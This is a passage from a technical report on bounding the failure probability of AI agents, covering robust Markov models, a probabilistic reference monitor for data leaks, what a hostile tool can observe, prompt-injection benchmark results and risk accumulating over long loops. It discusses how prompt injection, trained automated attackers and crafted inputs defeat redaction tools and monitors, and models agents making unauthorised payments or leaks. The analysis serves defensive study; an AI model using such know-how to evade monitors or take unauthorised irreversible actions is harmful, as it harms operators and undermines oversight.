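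The distinction does not always matter. In the running example, a higher share of hostile pages is worse at every step, so the bound is 11.2% whether h is fixed or can vary. Iyengar also proves, more generally, that for discounted rewards over an unlimited horizon, it makes no difference whether nature must repeat its choice each time a state recurs, provided that the limits are separate for each state and action and the decision maker follows a fixed table. The reasoning is close to the argument that the worst scheduler needs no memory, since a distribution that is worst in a state once is worst there every time. According to Suilen and colleagues, a similar result holds for the probability of reaching a state in an interval Markov chain. These results do not cover the folder example, because there a single rate governs two different states, one before the copy and one after it has failed.

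The right version for a tool depends largely on how quickly the tool's behaviour changes compared with how quickly the agent acts. Iyengar contrasts road traffic, which may be quite different by the time a driver returns to a junction, with a data network, where a message can return to the same node before conditions have changed. Two calls to a storage service within one second probably encounter the same load, so 0.25 is the fairer figure for the folder. If the calls are hours apart, or an attacker can influence the load, only 0.48 is safe.

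The worst case is also easier to compute when the probabilities can change. Nilim and El Ghaoui note that the problem seems hard to solve with fixed probabilities, so they estimate the limits as though the probabilities were fixed, then compute the worst case as though they could change. Any error is on the safe side, because the changing version includes the case where the probabilities stay fixed. Suilen and colleagues, citing Wiesemann and colleagues, report that a computer can evaluate a given strategy in polynomial time when each state and action has its own separate convex set of probabilities. When the probabilities in different states depend on each other, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known for all cases and most researchers believe none exists.

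The maximum failure probability is easier to find in some special cases. With one shared unknown, an analyst can write the failure probability as a formula, such as q(1 − q), and find its maximum. With a few possible situations, the analyst can calculate the failure probability in each and take the largest. If the storage service were either healthy all day, with q = 0.2, or overloaded all day, with q = 0.6, the two probabilities would be 0.16 and 0.24. *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) models an intermediate case, in which many transition probabilities depend on a small number of underlying factors. For an agent, one factor could be the load on a server that several tools share. In the paper's numerical experiments, this approach was less conservative than treating every state separately.

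### Known probabilities, unknown dependence

Even an analyst who knows the exact chance of every single fault may not know how often the faults coincide. If event A has probability a and event B has probability b, the chance that both happen can be anything between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

and the chance that at least one happens can be anything between

max(a, b) and min(1, a + b)

If two failures have probabilities a and b, the Fréchet bounds put the probability of both between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b), and the probability of at least one between max(a, b) and min(1, a + b). Assuming independence narrows these ranges to single values, ab and a + b − ab, but there is often little reason to expect an agent's failures to be independent. Suppose a redaction tool misses 10% of sensitive files and an agent runs it twice on each file. If the misses are independent, the failure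 rate is 1%. But a tool that overlooks a name the first time will probably overlook it again, and then the rate is still 10%.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, by Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, addresses this problem. It presents a reference monitor, a component that checks every tool call before it runs and that the agent and its tools cannot bypass. Earlier monitors of this type need a yes-or-no answer to questions such as "does this file contain personal data?", but real classifiers return probabilities, and converting each one to a yes or no too early loses information. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier gives two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being confidential. Both are below a threshold of 0.5, so a yes-or-no monitor lets the agent send text based on them. But the probability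 that at least one is confidential is 58.8% if they are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

In the main example, an agent runs four commands that redact a.txt, combine the result with b.txt, copy the combined file to res.txt, and send res.txt to an outside vendor. The monitor estimates a probability of 0.9 that a.txt is sensitive, 0.2 that b.txt is sensitive, and 0.1 that redaction fails. The outgoing file is sensitive if a.txt is sensitive and redaction fails, or if b.txt is sensitive.

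Under independence, the first route has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 27.2%. In the worst case, the total is 30.0%. Suppose the agent does this task 100 times. Redaction fails in 10 of these runs, and in the worst case a.txt is sensitive in all 10, perhaps because the tool fails on the kind of data that a.txt contains. The file b.txt is sensitive in 20 runs, and in the worst case none of these are among the 10, so the agent leaks something in 30 runs. In the best case, redaction fails only when a.txt is harmless, so the agent leaks something in only 20 runs.

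The gap of 2.8 percentage points changes the decision if the company blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more. Longer chains can produce much larger gaps. A leak that requires five safeguards to fail, each with probability 0.1, has a probability of one in 100,000 if the failures are independent, but one in ten if a single cause defeats all five.

### From an exact calculation to a fast one

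The monitor translates the agent's commands into rules in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. A copy is sensitive if the original is, a combined file is sensitive if either source is, and a redacted file is sensitive if the source is and redaction fails. The four commands produce six facts, each true or false. Three are inputs with estimated probabilities, and the other three follow from them.

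A "world" is one way of making all the facts true or false. The exact method, a linear program, treats the probability μ(x) of each world x as an unknown and looks for the values that make a leak most likely:

maximise Σ μ(x) over all worlds x in which the outgoing file is sensitive

The probabilities must be nonnegative and add up to 1. Any world that breaks a rule, such as one in which the original is sensitive but its copy is not, must have probability 0. The worlds in which a given input is true must have a total probability within that input's estimated limits. The program does not assume independence, so its maximum covers every possible pattern of correlation. It also covers uncertain probabilities, because the inputs can be intervals.

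Six facts give 2⁶ = 64 worlds, of which only eight obey the rules. Thirty facts give more than a billion, far too many for a monitor that has to answer before the agent's next action. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. In the example, these probabilities fit in a symmetric 7 × 7 matrix with 28 separate entries, one of which is always 1.

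These entries are enough to express the rules, because any Datalog derivation can be broken into steps with at most two inputs, and each such step becomes a linear equation. For redaction, the probability that the redacted file is sensitive equals the joint probability of "a.txt is sensitive" and "redaction fails". For combining two files, the rule is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, because any weighted sum of a constant and the facts, counting true as 1 and false as 0, has an average square of at least zero. Maximising over such matrices is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves in polynomial time.

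This shortcut never understates the risk. Any set of world probabilities that the exact program allows determines a matrix of single and joint probabilities. This matrix satisfies every condition of the semidefinite program and gives the same leak probability. The relaxed maximum is therefore at least as large as the exact one, so if it is below the company's threshold, the exact worst case is too.

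Some matrices also satisfy all the conditions without coming from any real distribution. In the redaction example, the conditions printed in the paper allow the joint entry for "a.txt is sensitive" and "redaction fails" to reach 0.18, although redaction fails with probability only 0.1. They also allow another joint entry to be negative. The relaxed maximum is then 49.8%, while the exact maximum is 30.0%. Adding the Fréchet bounds for each pair of facts lowers the relaxed maximum to 30.0%, and the proof still works because every real distribution satisfies these bounds. The reported test results are so close to the exact answers that the tested program probably included these bounds or something similar.

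### Tests against other monitors

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 recorded sequences of agent actions from Intercode-NL2Bash, a set of command-line tasks, and 377 from ATBench, a benchmark for agent safety. The Intercode tasks include no transfers to outsiders, so the team added one at the end of each.

They compared three alternatives. Praline, a system from 2025, also computes bounds that hold under correlation, but it can run out of time and fall back on looser ones. A Monte Carlo method simulates 10,000 cases, assuming that all inputs are independent. A deterministic monitor turns each probability into a yes or no, and the table uses the cut-off that gave it the best overall results. "Security" is the share of actions above the risk threshold that the monitor blocked. "Utility" is the share of blocked actions that were above the threshold.

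| Risk threshold | Method | Intercode utility | Intercode security | ATBench utility | ATBench security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Semidefinite program | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | Praline | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | Monte Carlo | 1.000 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.884 |
| 0.2 | Deterministic | 0.986 | 0.716 | 1.000 | 0.835 |
| 0.5 | Semidefinite program | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
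| 0.5 | Praline | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | Monte Carlo | 1.000 | 0.702 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| 0.5 | Deterministic | 1.000 | 0.702 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 0.8 | Semidefinite program | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | Praline | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | Monte Carlo | 1.000 | 0.636 | 1.000 | 0.787 |
| 0.8 | Deterministic | 0.969 | 0.939 | 0.949 | 0.965 |

The semidefinite program was faster than Praline on Intercode, averaging 221 milliseconds to Praline's 1,015, and on ATBench, averaging 303 to Praline's 7,227. Both methods had perfect scores on six further tasks about leaks in cryptographic software, but the semidefinite program was slower there, taking 1,927 milliseconds to Praline's 330.

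These scores measure how well each method reproduces the answers of the exact linear program. An action counted as unsafe if that program put its worst-case risk above the threshold, and the team did not count actual leaks. The proof already predicts the semidefinite program's perfect security, so its high utility is the more informative result. The team also simulated the input probabilities, generating random limits for the classifiers and random failure rates for redaction, so the tests don't show how well the method works with a real classifier's errors. The team excluded Intercode and ATBench tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules combined because the exact program cannot handle large cases.

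In the table, Monte Carlo draws each input probability at random from within its limits, while the exact program can use the upper limit. When the team repeated the Intercode test with Monte Carlo using the upper limits, its security was 0.958, 0.830 and 0.939 at the three thresholds. Its poor results in the table thus seem to come more from the random draws than from the assumption of independence.

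Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If ten files each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, independence puts the chance that at least one is sensitive at 40%. If the files are copies of one another, the chance is only 5%. In a version of the Intercode test where all the input files were positively correlated, Monte Carlo's utility at the 0.2 threshold fell to 0.606, so about four in ten of its blocks were unnecessary. The semidefinite program, which could use the information about correlation, kept a utility of 0.982.

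### What the monitor has to assume

Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the tools, the policy and the failure rates, and who can plant instructions that take over the agent. But they assume that the attacker can't affect whether a tool fails. They suggest this assumption could be justified if the tool receives only trusted input or withstands the changes an attacker could make, but they treat checking it as out of scope.

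For a redaction tool that processes text from strangers, the assumption is doubtful. An engineer may have measured a 10% failure rate on a representative set of documents, but an attacker can write a document unlike those, for instance with account numbers spelled out in words. If that always defeats the tool, the failure probability in the example is 1, and the worst-case risk rises from 30% to 100%. Allowing for every possible correlation does not help, because the monitor still uses the given probability for each individual event. An engineer who distrusts a tool can set its upper limit to 1, which turns its failure back into an open choice. The monitor would then block the transfer in the example at any threshold.

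The rules must also describe correctly what each tool does. That is easy for a command that copies a file, but some commands run other commands, and these had to be modeled by hand even in the simple Intercode tasks. Many agents also write and run their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance. A wrong rule can do more harm than a wrong probability. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and then type its contents into a new one. If the rules treat every new file as clean, the monitor puts the leak probability at zero, and widening the input intervals would not correct that.

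The bounds can also become useless on long runs. With 20 source files, each sensitive with probability 5%, the chance that a file combining them all is sensitive is 64.2% under independence, but the worst case is 20 × 5%, or 100%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can rise to 1 even when every individual probability is small, and that any method that assumes nothing about dependence has the same problem. Knowing more about the files helps. An operator who knows that the 20 files are copies of one original can lower the bound to 5%, and one who knows that they come from unrelated sources may be able to justify assuming independence. Without such knowledge, the monitor has to block the action or ask a person to approve it, and people who receive too many of these requests tend to stop reading them.

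## What a hostile tool can see and remember

The worst-case calculations so far let the tool base every choice on the full state of the run. Real tools usually see much less. A search service, for example, receives the agent's queries but not the reasoning behind them. The worst case for the web-reading agent is still 64.2%, because an attacker can send a hostile page every time without seeing anything. But when an agent's safety depends on the attacker not knowing something, what the attacker can see can change the bound completely.

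### One corrupted source among ten

Suppose an agent needs an exchange rate, so it picks one of ten data sources at random and acts on the answer. An attacker can corrupt one source, and the agent fails if it uses that one. The failure probability is 10% if the attacker has to pick a source without seeing the agent's choice, and 100% if the attacker sees that choice first.

Write i for the source that the agent draws and j for the one that the attacker corrupts, and let 1[i = j] equal 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. The two probabilities are

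Draw hidden: max over j of (1/10) Σᵢ 1[i = j] = 1/10

Draw visible: (1/10) Σᵢ (max over j of 1[i = j]) = 1

The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. An attacker who can see the draw can pick a different j for each of the ten possible draws, while one who can't must use the same j for all of them.

Standard MDP analysis makes the second calculation whenever the model places the attacker's choice after the draw. The draw leads to one of ten states, a scheduler may choose a different action in each, and Bellman's recursion gives all ten the value 1. Analysts will often build the model in this order because the agent draws before it calls the tool, and the tool's output is chosen only when the call is made. An ordinary MDP cannot express that the ten states look identical to the attacker.

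Giro and D'Argenio (2007) make the same point with a coin in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*. One man tosses it and hides the result, and another guesses heads or tails. The guesser should be right half the time, but the standard analysis gives a maximum probability of 1 for a correct guess, because it includes a scheduler that looks at the coin and then picks the guess. For an agent, the standard analysis therefore shows no benefit from defences that rely on unpredictability, such as inspecting at random moments or choosing at random among ten sources instead of always using the same one.

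### Fixed, reactive and all-seeing attackers

A scheduler with limited information has to act in the same way after any two histories that it cannot tell apart. If o(h) is what the attacker has observed by the end of history h, a scheduler σ must satisfy

σ(h) = σ(h′) whenever o(h) = o(h′)

If o(h) contains only the number of steps so far, the attacker has to write the whole sequence of outputs in advance, as when someone publishes a web page and never changes it. If o(h) contains the calls the tool has received, the attacker can react to them. If o(h) is the entire history, the attacker also sees the agent's private state and its random draws. An attacker with more information can still use every strategy available with less, so the maximum failure probability can only stay the same or rise. A bound for an attacker who sees the entire history therefore also holds for the other two, but a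 bound for a fixed sequence of outputs is not guaranteed to hold for the others.

A longer version of the example shows that memory matters too. The agent consults a source in each of three rounds and fails if it ever uses a corrupted one. It either draws one source at the start and keeps it, or draws again every round.

| Attacker | Agent keeps one source | Agent draws again each round |
|---|---|---|
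| Corrupts the same source throughout | 10% | 27.1% |
| Corrupts a different source each round, seeing nothing | 30% | 27.1% |
| Sees which source the agent used in earlier rounds | 100% | 27.1% |
| Sees the current draw before choosing | 100% | 100% |

Keeping one source for every round works better against an attacker who never changes targets, but it fails completely against one who can see earlier rounds, because the first round reveals which source the second will use. Drawing a new source each round prevents the attacker from benefiting from past draws. An engineer therefore has to decide what to assume the attacker can see before choosing between the designs.

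The agent partly controls what a hostile tool can see. Every argument it sends to a tool reveals something, and an agent that pastes its conversation into each call reveals nearly everything. Two tools with the same owner can also pool what they see. If the tools are truly separate, the appropriate model has distributed schedulers, where each component makes its own choices in isolation and uses only what the others have already communicated to it (*Late Weak Bisimulation for Markov Automata*, 2012).

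Random choices are secret only if the attacker can't reproduce them. An agent with a fixed random seed may make the same "random" draw every time, so anyone with a copy of the agent can learn the result beforehand. If the attacker has a 5% chance of learning the draw, the failure probability in the one-round example rises from 10% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5%. This is a good reason to be cautious about any bound that depends on secrecy, and some analysts will prefer to assume an all-seeing attacker for that reason alone.

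### Why limited information is hard to analyse

Bellman's recursion finds the attacker's best action separately in each state. An attacker with limited information has to pick one action for all the states that look alike, and the best choice depends on how likely each of those states is, given everything the attacker has done and observed so far. The analyst therefore has to track the attacker's belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states. Even a model with a few states can produce infinitely many beliefs if the loop has no fixed length.

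The same difficulty arises in planning, when a robot or a doctor has to act without seeing the full state of the world. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that some of these planning problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Their proof concerns probabilistic finite automata, which have finitely many states and read a word one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves the automaton to a new state with known probabilities, but whoever writes the word never sees the state. The problem is to find how likely the automaton is to reach a particular state when given the best possible word.

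An agent can be modelled as the automaton, with the word as a sequence of tool outputs written in advance and the particular state as the unsafe one. Suppose we are guaranteed that either some sequence of outputs makes the agent fail with probability above 99%, or no sequence makes it fail with probability above 1%. By the result of Madani and colleagues, no algorithm can always tell which is true. This holds even though the attacker never reacts to anything, and the 1% could be any other fixed margin.

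Giro and D'Argenio extend the result to distributed schedulers. They build a system in which one component behaves like the automaton and the other chooses the next symbol but can read only its own earlier choices. Each word then corresponds to a deterministic strategy for the second component. Random strategies have no advantage, because for any horizon N, their random choices can be replaced one at a time with whichever single action makes failure within N steps most likely, and the probability never falls. Any algorithm that could approximate the maximum failure probability would therefore solve the automaton problem, which is impossible.

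So no algorithm can compute the worst-case failure probability for every such system, or even estimate it to within 40 percentage points. An operator would want to know whether it is below a threshold such as 0.01, and no algorithm can always decide that either.

A program can try longer and longer strategies, and if the worst case is above the threshold, it will eventually find one that proves this. If the worst case is below the threshold, the program may search forever, because there is always a longer strategy that might do better. Failing to find an attack therefore never proves safety, however long the search runs.

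The result rules out a general tool that does for attackers with limited information what PRISM and Storm do for attackers that see everything. It may still be possible to bound the failure probability of a particular agent, as in the ten-source example, which took a few lines of arithmetic.

### Restrictions that make the problem solvable

The worst case can be computed if the number of steps is fixed, because the attacker then has finitely many strategies without randomness, and the argument about random choices shows that the worst of these is the worst overall. Most deployed agents have a step limit, so undecidability in the strict sense doesn't affect them, but the amount of computation required still does. If an attacker chooses between two kinds of page in each of 20 iterations and sees nothing, there are about a million possible sequences, which a computer can check. If the attacker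 also gets one yes-or-no observation between iterations, there are 1,048,575 situations to plan for and 2^1,048,575 strategies. Some methods avoid listing every strategy, but the general problem remains hard.

An analysis can also limit the attacker's memory. Giro and D'Argenio describe 1999 work by de Alfaro on attackers who see part of the current state and remember nothing. That problem is NP-hard, but an algorithm exists for it. The result is a valid bound only if the tool has no memory. Against the agent that keeps one source for three rounds, an attacker without memory can't count the rounds, so it does best by picking a source at random each time, which succeeds with probability 27.1%. An attacker who remembers which sources it has tried succeeds with probability 30%. An analyst who assumed no memory for convenience would therefore underestimate the worst case.

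Assuming that the memory is finite, without bounding its size, doesn't help here. Every finite sequence of outputs needs only a finite memory, so the attacker can still get as close to the maximum as before. *Verifying nondeterministic probabilistic channel systems against ω-regular linear-time properties* shows that the same assumption does make some problems decidable for systems that communicate over message channels. These are questions such as whether an event has a positive probability, not how large the probability is.

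The minimum probability of reaching a state is also easier to approximate than the maximum. Giro and D'Argenio left open whether the minimum can be approximated, and *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2010) gives a method for automata. This would be useful for a requirement such as "the agent eventually raises an alarm, whatever sequence the tool sends", where a hostile tool tries to minimize the probability of an alarm.

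An analyst can often avoid this problem. The all-seeing worst case is quick to compute and never underestimates the failure probability, so if that bound is acceptable, the analyst doesn't need to know what the attacker sees. If it isn't, the designer may be able to have the agent draw a new source each round after the attacker has committed to a choice. As long as old draws no longer matter, the state then contains no useful secret, and an ordinary MDP with the attacker's move placed before the draw gives the correct 27.1% for three rounds. The problem remains hard when a secret lasts, as when the agent keeps one source for the whole task.

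### What laboratories measure

Laboratories that sell agents test them against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read. Some publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported how attack success against Claude Fable 5.1 varied with the number of attempts, using a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a graphical interface, and each attack tries to cause an irreversible harm such as a data leak or an unwanted payment. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, choosing those that worked well across several models.

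| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test.

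These are large improvements. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates for that older model of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would be misleading. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success about 99% of the time, so some scenarios must be much more resistant than others. Success rates also depend on the type of task. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but 17.8% at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

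All of the benchmark figures are average-case figures. If p(a) is the probability that attack a succeeds, and a₁ to aₘ are the attacks in the set, then

(1/m) Σ p(aₖ) ≤ max over k of p(aₖ) ≤ sup over all a of p(a)

The benchmark estimates the quantity on the left, but a worst-case bound needs an upper limit on the quantity on the right. Apart from sampling error, a measured success rate is therefore a lower limit on the worst case. More attempts from the same set bring the figure closer to the middle quantity, but they don't measure attacks that nobody has written yet. Anthropic also excludes models that the competitions targeted from its comparisons, so the attackers developed these attacks against models other than the ones being compared.

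A second test in the same system card shows how much the average and the worst case can differ. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The last column adds Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

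| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 | 34.09%, 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

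Opus 5's failure rate on the same scenarios rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because the attacker improved. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but much less safe against the second. Someone may train a better attacker next year, so 90.93% is not an upper limit.

The results for Fable 5.1 are for the combined system that customers use rather than Fable 5.1 alone, because a classifier hands requests that look like cybersecurity work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, the classifier handed over about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was against the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

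Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive" because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the target and risk detection when they keep trying. This argument about what the attacker can see and remember is fair for an attack on one well-monitored company, but weaker for content that many agents read. Anthropic also points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes, which gives the attacker a thousand attempts while each target sees at most one.

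Fixed test sets also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests, and that the company had trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. Such attackers can raise the known lower bound on the worst-case failure probability much faster than a fixed list can, but they can't establish an upper bound.

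The problem also affects the worst-case calculations. A real operator would probably use a test like these to estimate the web-reading agent's leak probability for a hostile page, so far assumed to be 0.05. If attempts are independent, the 2.68% from the first test of Opus 5 gives a 41.9% probability of a leak after 20 hostile pages. The 90.93% from the second test gives 99.2% after only two. Taking the maximum over every order of ordinary and hostile pages doesn't account for untried attacks if the probability for a hostile page describes only attacks that somebody has tried. To cover every possible page, the analyst has to set that probability to 1, unless some control outside the language model blocks the leak whatever the page contains.

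## How risk accumulates over a long loop

An operator often knows more about one iteration than about a whole run. A test may show that a safeguard stops 95% of attacks on a single task, while the deployed agent works through hundreds of tasks unsupervised. Estimating the risk of the run from the risk of one iteration requires an assumption about how the iterations are related, and a wrong assumption can make the estimate far too high or far too low.

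### Adding risks and compounding them

Let pᵢ be the probability that iteration i causes a failure. The union bound is

Pr(at least one failure in N iterations) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

The probability that a run fails is at most the sum of its iterations' failure risks, because the sum counts a failed run once for each iteration that fails. This bound holds even if the failures are dependent and the risks differ between iterations. If an agent reads 18 pages with a risk of 0.001 each and makes two payments with a risk of 0.01 each, it fails with probability at most 3.8%. Engineers can also use the bound to set a risk limit per iteration. An average risk of at most 0.00001 is enough to keep the total for 1,000 iterations within 1%.

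The union bound is close to the compounded probability when the sum of the per-iteration probabilities is small. At 5% per iteration, the bound reaches 100% after 20 iterations and is no longer informative. The dependence-free bounds on long chains of tool calls approach 1 in the same way.

A sharper total is possible if the analyst knows the conditional risk hᵢ, the probability that iteration i fails given that no earlier iteration has. To get through N iterations safely, a run has to survive the first, then survive the second having survived the first, and so on:

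Pr(no failure in N iterations) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_N)

This holds however the iterations depend on each other. If every hᵢ equals e, the probability of failure is exactly 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ. This formula gives an upper bound if no hᵢ exceeds e, because every factor is then at least 1 − e, and a lower bound if no hᵢ is below e. Independence with equal risks is only one way to get a constant conditional risk. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats success given earlier success as the relevant quantity at each step, rather than the step's overall success rate.

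At 5% per iteration, the formula gives a 48.7% chance of at least one failure after 13 iterations and 51.2% after 14. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how failures could accumulate over a loop when a defence is 95% effective on one task. The table compares compounding with two extremes. In every cell, each iteration fails in 5% of all runs.

| Iterations | Failures always fall in the same runs | Conditional risk is always 5% | No run fails twice |
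|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 14 | 5% | 51.2% | 70% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

An attacker can raise the failure probability of a 20-iteration run to 100% even when any given iteration fails in only 5% of runs. Suppose the attacker has one attack that always works and places it at a random iteration in each run. Compounding the 5% would give a failure probability of 64.2%, which is too low because the conditional risk rises as the run goes on. It is 1/20 at the first iteration, 1/19 after one safe iteration, and 1 at the last iteration if all the others were safe.

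The compounding formula gives an upper bound only if the limit on the risk holds regardless of what has already happened in the run. The same condition applied to the earlier limit on the share of hostile pages.

### Retries and correlated failures

Compounding can also overstate the risk. Suppose a filter misses 5% of hostile messages and always gives the same answer to the same message. An attacker who picks one hostile message at random and sends it 14 times gets through with probability 5%, because the last 13 attempts only repeat the result of the first. With 14 unrelated messages, the probability is 51.2%. For 14 rewordings of one idea, it is probably in between, but it can't be calculated from the filter's 95% success rate alone.

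Wu and colleagues measured how often agents were compromised in loops of different lengths. They gave agents sequences of 5, 10 or 20 tasks, with safeguards that reset for each task, and ran 485 attacked sequences at each length. Attacks succeeded in 2.9% of sequences at 5 iterations, 6.2% at 10 and 6.2% at 20. If agents not yet compromised faced the same risk at every iteration, a rate of 2.9% at 5 iterations would imply 5.7% at 10, close to the measurement, and 11.1% at 20, well above it. In the longest sequences, agents were first compromised only at iteration 3 or 8.

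Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a constant risk is "a modelling assumption", and it is wrong for a deterministic safeguard that blocks the same payload every time. Their set-up favoured such behaviour because all models ran at temperature zero and a cache returned the stored reply whenever a request exactly repeated an earlier one. The plateau might not appear if an attacker rewrote each failed attempt or an agent sampled its answers, so it is weak evidence about loops much longer than 20 iterations.

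Failures also cluster when some runs are riskier than others. If one run in ten faces a 50% risk at every iteration and the rest face none, 5% of runs fail at the first iteration, but only 10% have failed after 14 iterations, compared with 51.2% if every run faced an independent 5% risk at each iteration.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the same direction in *APIFlow-Bench*. They tested 19 language models as agents that call web services, both on chains of up to 20 subtasks and on each subtask alone. The agents completed 74.4% of the 20-subtask chains, while multiplying the separate success rates predicts 41.4%. One likely reason is that an agent that copes with the early parts of a simulated service tends to cope with the later parts too. Another is that the grading checks only the final subtask and the earlier results it depends on, so an agent can pass a chain despite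 slips that would fail a subtask on its own. Wan and colleagues don't measure how much each reason contributes.

Within a run, agents are also more likely to make a mistake after a wrong step than after a correct one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, 40.4% of steps are wrong after a wrong step, compared with 3.0% after a correct one. In computer use, the figures are 58.1% and 5.3%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation, based on 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems annotated by the language model Claude. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction.

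Such clustering can make the independence assumption too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on the unsafe set. The software engineering figures can be modelled as a Markov chain with two states, "last step correct" and "last step wrong", in which 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If a single wrong step counts as failure, assuming independence at that rate gives a failure probability of about 62% over 20 steps. The correct figure for a run that starts in the "last step correct" state is about 46%, because the chance of a wrong step after a correct one is only 3.0%. But if harm takes two wrong steps in a row, such as choosing the wrong folder and then confirming its deletion, independence is too optimistic. The long-run chance that both steps in a given consecutive pair are wrong is 1.9%, over eight times the 0.23% obtained by assuming independence.

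### Whether the risk stays steady over a task

Ord concluded in 2026 that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on, reversing an earlier view that the risk is constant. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) had modelled agents as having a fixed chance of failure for every minute that a human would need for the task. On that model, the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as the longest it completes half of the time.

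Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these data can't establish whether risk falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per step and the other half a constant 20%. Across all tasks, the risk at the first step is 10.5%. By the eleventh step, most of the hard tasks have already failed, so the risk among the surviving runs is about 3.0%. The pooled curve falls although no task has become safer. Zhao proves that curves of the type fitted to these data are compatible with a constant risk within each task, and even with a rising one. An operator therefore can't use a falling pooled curve to argue that the late iterations of a particular task are safe.

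Measurements on short tasks can mislead too, because a step may be harder when it belongs to a longer task. Zhao ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, using a task in which a program could check each step. In all four, doubling the number of requested steps lowered average accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the drop. A value of e measured in a 10-step test may therefore be too small even for the first 10 steps of a 20-step run.

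### A bound that does not grow with the horizon

If an agent has a conditional probability of at least 5% of taking an unauthorised irreversible action at every iteration, and nothing stops it, the expected number of such actions over 1,000 iterations is at least 50. Wu and colleagues prove that a system outside the agent, such as their LoopHarness, can end this growth if it keeps count across iterations and can halt the loop.

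Theorem 5 in the paper divides unauthorised actions into visible and invisible ones. A visible action, such as a payment to an account outside the permitted list, breaks a written rule, so a program can recognise it from the record of the call without using a language model. An invisible action satisfies every written rule but is not what the operator wanted, such as paying an approved supplier for a forged invoice.

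LoopHarness halts the agent when its count of visible unauthorised actions reaches a budget B. The proof needs three assumptions:

- **A counted gate.** Every irreversible call passes through one gate that records it. At most m such calls run in an iteration, and at most m run between one check of the count and the next.
- **A detection floor.** If an iteration contains an invisible unauthorised action, a checker flags it with probability at least d, whatever has happened before, and any flag halts the loop.
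- **A count that never falls.** No restart, restored memory or action by the attacker can lower it.

The theorem then states, for any number of iterations and any attacker who adapts to the whole history,

visible unauthorised actions ≤ B + m − 1, in every run

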